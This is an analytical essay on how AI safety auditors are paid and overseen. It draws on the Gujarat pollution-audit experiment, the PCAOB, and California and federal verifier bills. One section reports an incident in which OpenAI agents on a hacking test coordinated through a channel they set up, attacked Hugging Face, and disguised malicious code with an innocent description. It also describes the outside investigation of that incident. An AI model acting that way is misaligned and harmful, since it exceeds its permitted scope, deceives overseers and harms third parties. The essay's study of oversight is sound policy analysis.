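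In December 2026 California lawmakers proposed a more intrusive measure, the Assure Act, which would place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). A resident auditor could watch staff decide whether to release a model, and could see a worrying test result before anyone had time to explain it away. She could also learn promptly when an agent causes trouble during testing, whereas an auditor who visits once a year may find out months later. But she might come to see things as the company does. Some of the engineers who acted for the FAA inside Boeing kept quiet about MCAS, though they were Boeing employees, so the comparison is unfair to an auditor paid by someone else.

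### Would verifiers compete to be strict or lenient?

The 2025 draft of SB 813 predicted "a race to the top for transparency and safety". The Judiciary Committee's analysis predicted the opposite, because certifiers that compete for business have a reason to lower their standards. Which prediction is right depends mainly on what developers gain from a certificate and what they lose if it turns out to be worthless.

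Ball's collective punishment makes a lenient private regulator less attractive to a developer as the regulator gains other clients. Suppose a lenient regulator saves the developer $4 million a year compared with a strict one. The developer's legal protection is worth $50 million a year, and it loses that protection if its regulator loses its licence. Each of the lenient regulator's other clients has a 1% chance every year of causing a disaster that makes the regulator lose its licence. With one other client, the developer's expected loss is 1% of $50 million, or $0.5 million, so it should choose the lenient regulator. With nine others, the chance that at least one causes such a disaster is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%. The expected loss is then $4.3 million, so the developer should choose the strict regulator.

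So the threat discourages developers from crowding into one lenient body, as Ball intended, but it has three weaknesses. First, there are only a few frontier developers, so the crowd may never be large enough. Second, the government may not dare to carry out the threat, because stripping most of the industry of legal protection in one day would be drastic. If developers expected the commission to act only half the time, the expected loss would fall to about $2.2 million, and the lenient regulator would be cheaper again. Third, Ball does not specify how long the innocent clients would go without protection. If they could join another body within three months, they would lose a quarter of a year's protection, worth about $12.5 million, and the expected loss would be roughly $1.1 million.

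Developers have no protection to lose under California's enacted law, so it carries no such threat. Its effect depends on who reads the assessment results. A hospital or bank that buys AI may prefer a product that passed a demanding assessment, and Ball expects this kind of reputation to matter more to developers than a government fine. But buyers have to know which assessments are demanding. The 2025 draft would have required certifiers to report their combined assessment results every year. The final law requires IVOs to report their methods, their funding and changes to their governance, but not how many systems they examined or how many did badly. Without those numbers, neither buyers nor the state can tell a strict IVO from a lenient one.

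The rule about evidence may do more to make audits strict. An audit does not settle a lawsuit, so the victim's lawyers can challenge it, and a lenient audit will be easy to challenge. A developer that expects to end up in court therefore has a reason to pay for an audit that will withstand questioning. Under a full liability shield, any valid certificate would have protected the developer equally well, so the developer would have had a reason to buy the cheapest one.

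The federal draft would guarantee demand for IVOs by requiring large developers to hire one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* states that IVOs would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. One argument for immunity is that few firms would agree to audit a frontier developer if one oversight could bankrupt them. But immunity would remove the kind of pressure that patients with faulty implants eventually put on TÜV Rheinland, and developers would still be free to choose the least demanding IVO.

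CAISI would then be the main check, since it could revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and lets it pay experts more than the normal government scale. That might be enough for its staff to repeat some of the IVOs' tests and find out which IVOs had been lenient.

None of these schemes stops developers from choosing and paying their own verifiers, an arrangement that has made auditors lenient in other industries. One remedy in Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposals is to pay evaluators from government money or a common fund, so that none depends on a particular developer.

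## Who pays the auditors and who checks them

An auditor who fails a client may lose the client. Let V be the profit she gives up by reporting a failure honestly, p the chance that somebody catches her if she passes the client instead, and L what she would then lose in fines, lawsuits and other business. Passing a failing client pays if

V > p × L

Suppose an AI auditor expects to make $200,000 a year in profit from a developer for five years, so keeping the client is worth $1 million (V). If leniency has a 5% chance of being detected (p) and detection would cost her $5 million (L), her expected loss is $250,000, so leniency is more profitable than honesty. To reverse this, a government would have to raise p above 20%, raise L above $20 million or cut V below $250,000. If the developer also buys advice from her at a profit of $500,000 a year, V rises to $3.5 million, which is why ISO/IEC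 42006 bans certification bodies from consulting.

Larger fines for auditors are the least promising remedy for bad AI audits. A small audit firm with $3 million in assets cannot pay a $20 million fine. A bad audit is also unlikely to be detected unless someone repeats the work, because a dangerous model may do no visible harm for years. The remaining options are checking the auditors' work and changing who hires and pays them.

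### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on both remedies comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution board. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

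*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that regulators, auditors and factory owners all called the audit reports unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

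The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile mills, around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, the researchers changed the audit system for 233 randomly chosen factories. The other 240 kept the old system.

| Change | How it worked | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept | Lowers V, because the factory cannot replace a strict auditor |
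| Payment | A common pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per audit | Lowers V, because the fee does not depend on the factory |
| Repeat checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later | Raises p |
| Accuracy pay, in the second year only | The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Raises L |

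Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some factories under the old system. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, and 73% as just below it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit and 19% were just below it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

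At the factories with the new system, that figure was about 5%, roughly 80% lower. Auditors still reported a suspiciously high share of dust readings just below the limit (39%, compared with 14% in the repeat checks), so the reform did not end false reporting.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at the factories with the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting better auditors. It is also evidence against an argument from psychology, cited by Duflo and colleagues, that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot be impartial, since these auditors were much more truthful when they had a financial reason to be.

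Pollution was also lower at the factories with the new system than at the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for some of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

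The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the factory's electricity in over 70% of cases. For pollution up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%. Honest audits changed factories' behavior where a bad report had serious consequences. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

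### Which change did the work

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, even though the factories were getting cleaner. Auditors whose readings had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at factories under the old system. These patterns suggest that checks and rewards mattered, but neither comparison was randomised.

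Higher fees alone were probably not enough. A firm that worked under both systems had the extra money at every factory it visited, yet it reported more honestly only where the new rules applied. The changes also support one another. A reputation for leniency remains valuable if a common pool pays the auditors but factories still choose them. Even when the state assigns auditors, they can invent readings or take bribes if nobody checks their work. For AI, a common pool would be the easiest part of the reform to copy, but perhaps the least effective if adopted alone.

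### Would it work for a handful of AI companies?

In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days later and compare the two readings. An overseer could likewise repeat an auditor's tests on a frozen version of a model and compare the results. The overseer would have more trouble checking an auditor's opinion that a company's safety culture is good or that its argument for releasing a model is sound. Auditors whose pay depended on repeatable tests might neglect those judgments.

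Random assignment is also harder with few audit firms. The experiment had 34 to 42 each year. If only three firms were competent to audit frontier developers and one was lenient, each developer would still have a one-in-three chance of drawing the lenient one. An auditor at a frontier developer might also need months to learn how the company works, whereas a new auditor in the experiment could start measuring on the first day. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases, which would save effort but give the auditor and the company more time to become friendly.

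Having few developers makes checking easier, however. With five developers, an overseer could recheck part of every audit instead of drawing a sample. If each annual audit cost $1 million and each recheck cost a fifth as much, the rechecks would cost only $1 million a year.

The biggest difference may be the consequences of a bad report. The pollution board could cut off a factory's electricity, while Illinois can seek at most $1 million for a developer's first violation. The Gujarat evidence suggests that better audits would produce more honest reports about AI developers, but I expect much less change in what the developers do unless the penalties are larger. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the people who did the rechecks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

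### How American accounting got an overseer

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid its debts. The next year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects and investigates those firms, and can fine them. The act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator that supervises the PCAOB, wanted a rule requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt one.

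A levy on public companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Congress mostly left V in the inequality unchanged and raised p and L.

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits at least 100 public companies, and otherwise at least once every three years. Inspectors pick some of the firm's audits and examine whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB publishes the serious deficiencies. It keeps criticisms of a firm's internal quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then. In September it published parts of two earlier reports for this reason (PCAOB, 2026). This rule gives firms a good reason to fix problems, but their clients may not hear about a weakness for a year.

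Inspectors have found many deficient audits, even at the four largest firms, which audit companies worth about 80% of the American stock market. In both 2022 and 2023, 26% of these firms' inspected audits had a serious deficiency, falling to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026). Smaller firms did worse, with 2025 rates of 33% for Grant Thornton and 34% for BDO, according to Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The rate for audits of brokers was 66%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

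A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient, because an auditor with too little evidence may still reach the right conclusion. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because companies restate their accounts only when somebody finds a mistake, and an auditor who collects too little evidence is less likely to find one.

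### The overseer in 2026

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have eliminated the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Canadian Accountant reports that the budget was cut by 9% and the staff by about 5%, and that the levy fell by 18.4% to $306 million.

The board's disciplinary actions also fell, from 51 in an earlier year to 37 in 2025, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). That averages less than half a million dollars per action, which is not much of a deterrent if a client is worth several million.

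It is unclear why the large firms improved so suddenly in the same year. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the odds of so large a fall at about 1 in 14,000. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits its $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that the PCAOB may have become lax. It notes that the PCAOB published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement but none for this one, and that the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, which could mean that some firms contested their findings. A year earlier, all four had the same date.

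The blog describes this as speculation. The high rates at Grant Thornton and BDO show that inspectors were still finding faults at some firms, but they are also consistent with an overseer that was lenient only towards the most powerful firms. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because firms may challenge draft findings and the law keeps those exchanges confidential.

The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, also wants to use each firm's internal assessments to identify risky audits for inspection, as Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports. He thinks this could let the board inspect more audits. Relying on those assessments could also direct inspectors away from problems that a firm has missed or hidden, so the board should keep choosing some audits at random.

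### An overseer for AI auditors

A similar body for AI would register the firms that audit developers and recheck some of their work every year. Suppose an auditor reports that a model helped with only 8 of 1,000 requests about biological weapons. The overseer's staff would rerun the test on the same version of the model, read the auditor's notes, ask what access the developer had refused, and check whether the auditor had left out any unfavourable results. The overseer could publish serious deficiencies, fine the auditor or ban it from further audits.

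In the earlier example, V was $1 million. If the overseer rechecks one audit in five and each recheck has an 80% chance of detecting leniency, p is 16%, and honesty is more profitable only if L exceeds $6.25 million. If it rechecks every audit, p is 80%, and L only has to exceed $1.25 million. Even a small audit firm could lose that much if it were banned from the market for a few years.

The closest proposal to this in Congress is the draft Great American AI Act's plan to license verifiers. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the later FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The point about records is a good one, because an overseer can check an old test only if the developer has kept the exact model, the settings and the raw answers,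 and developers replace their models far more often than companies close their books.

The PCAOB's recent history shows that an overseer can lose its funding and its board within a year if government policy changes. An AI overseer would be safer with a levy fixed by law for several years and staggered terms for its members. It should also publish what changed between its draft and final findings, with secrets removed, so that outsiders can tell whether the industry is improving or the overseer is weakening.

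### METR's inquiry into OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test found a way to communicate with one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents used the message board they had set up, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

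The investigators took no payment. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They needed AI to read that much material, and used an estimated $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's own models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the model that did the analysis came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

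Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the investigators warned that this reliance could weaken their work. For example, one agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent description, and the AI that summarised the transcript did not make the deception clear. The investigators found no evidence that the AI had misled them on purpose, but it would have been useful to have a different company's model review the transcript as well.

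OpenAI also controlled much of the inquiry. The agreement limited the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The excluded topics included how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread and whether OpenAI's own investigation was any good (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that they noted every removal important to their conclusions. They could not question the internal model responsible for most of the attack.

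In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, several people praised the work, but one argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could refuse access or stop supplying free credits next time if it disliked the result. This commenter wanted the law to give a neutral body the kind of access and editorial control that US transport accident investigators have.

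This criticism of the arrangement is right, but it is not evidence that the investigators were lenient. They published embarrassing findings and disclosed the limits on their work. But refusing a fee does not reduce V to zero if the investigator needs the company's permission to investigate again. METR is funded by donations, yet AI companies have given it access and credits for its research. Its pilot study of agents inside AI companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), also depended on the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

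OpenAI has since gone further, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including METR, to work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are well chosen but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. A company can narrow a voluntary promise like this whenever it wants, which is a good argument for putting access into law.

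### Four ways to pay

| Who pays | Why the auditor might be lenient | What might keep her honest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | She wants to keep the client | Her reputation, lawsuits and any overseer | The developer can look for a lenient auditor |
| All developers, through a levy | She may want favours or a job from the developer | Repeat checks by whoever runs the fund | Developers may try to control the fund |
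| An insurer | The insurer wants to sell the policy | The insurer pays claims if it passes a bad system | The policy covers only part of a disaster |
| The state | Officials may want to protect an important company | Courts, legislators and the press | Staff shortages and political pressure |

It is easiest to have the developer pay, because it needs the audit and has the money. This works tolerably where buyers can later see which auditors were wrong. When disasters are rare, buyers may never find out, or may find out too late. The implant maker PIP, for example, paid its certifier for years while women received faulty implants.

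Developers could afford a levy. If ten developers with a combined revenue of $100 billion a year each paid 0.02% of their revenue, the fund would collect $20 million, enough for a $1 million audit of each developer and 25 inquiries that used as much computing as METR's. Investigators would no longer need free credits from the company they were investigating, and could pay for another company's model to read the transcripts. The fund or a public body would also have to assign the auditors, because a levy does little good if developers still choose them.

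Insurance like that used with AIUC-1 is better suited to frequent, moderate losses than to disasters. If a policy pays at most $50 million and an accident causes $10 billion in damage, the insurer bears only 0.5% of the loss, so it has too little reason to pay for the most demanding tests.

A state can pay inspectors who do not need to please any developer and give them legal powers that no private auditor has. Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. But the FAA was short of experienced staff when it supervised Boeing, and an AI agency would have to compete for staff with some of the world's richest companies.

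I think a levy with assigned auditors is the best of these for frontier developers, if state employees recheck the results. This comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Insurance would suit ordinary products, and payment by the developer would be adequate for certificates that matter little.

### Checking auditors across borders

A national levy and overseer cover only the companies that the country can regulate, but a model trained in one country can be on sale in others the next day. Accreditation bodies already have an international network. If those of India and Canada recognise each other's work, a Canadian buyer can rely on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited Indian certifier without a second audit.

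This saves money and could spread competent auditing quickly, but it has no power over a developer that never applies for a certificate. Accreditation bodies also face their own version of the inequality because they evaluate one another. A body that fails a foreign counterpart may get unusually strict scrutiny when it is next evaluated.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose certifying states instead of companies. Governments would create an International AI Organization, which would set minimum standards and examine whether each state's regulation of AI met them. It would ask, for example, whether a country requires tests of dangerous models, has a regulator able to check them and acts on bad results. National regulators would still oversee the developers.

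The proposal would be enforced through trade restrictions. Member states would ban imports of goods that had AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain, and could refuse to export specialised chips to that country. Enforcing these bans could be a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. States would then have to cooperate to avoid punishing a rule-breaker, rather than to punish one, as is normally the case.

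Trager and colleagues propose a scheme that borrows from the international organisations for aviation and shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. It has the advantage of secrecy, because a government that may refuse to let foreign inspectors near its leading AI companies' models might still let them examine its regulator. States without the necessary experts could ask the proposed organisation to monitor companies for them. The scheme would cover only civilian AI and could start with a small group of countries.

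The import ban looks much harder to enforce in 2026 than it did in 2023. AI now writes software and helps run companies of every kind, so customs officers would struggle to find goods with no AI in their supply chain, let alone trace each model's country of origin. Banning only access to the models, together with the controls on chips, would be more practical.

An organisation that certified states would face the same incentive problem as one that certified developers. If it found that the United States or China, home to the leading developers, did not meet the standard, refusing the certificate would cut the other members off from many of the best models, and the organisation might lose one of its largest funders. It would therefore have a very strong incentive to grant the certificate. The organisation would need secure funding, published findings and inspectors from several countries to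 have much chance of refusing a powerful state. Even then, its members would have to be willing to accept these losses.
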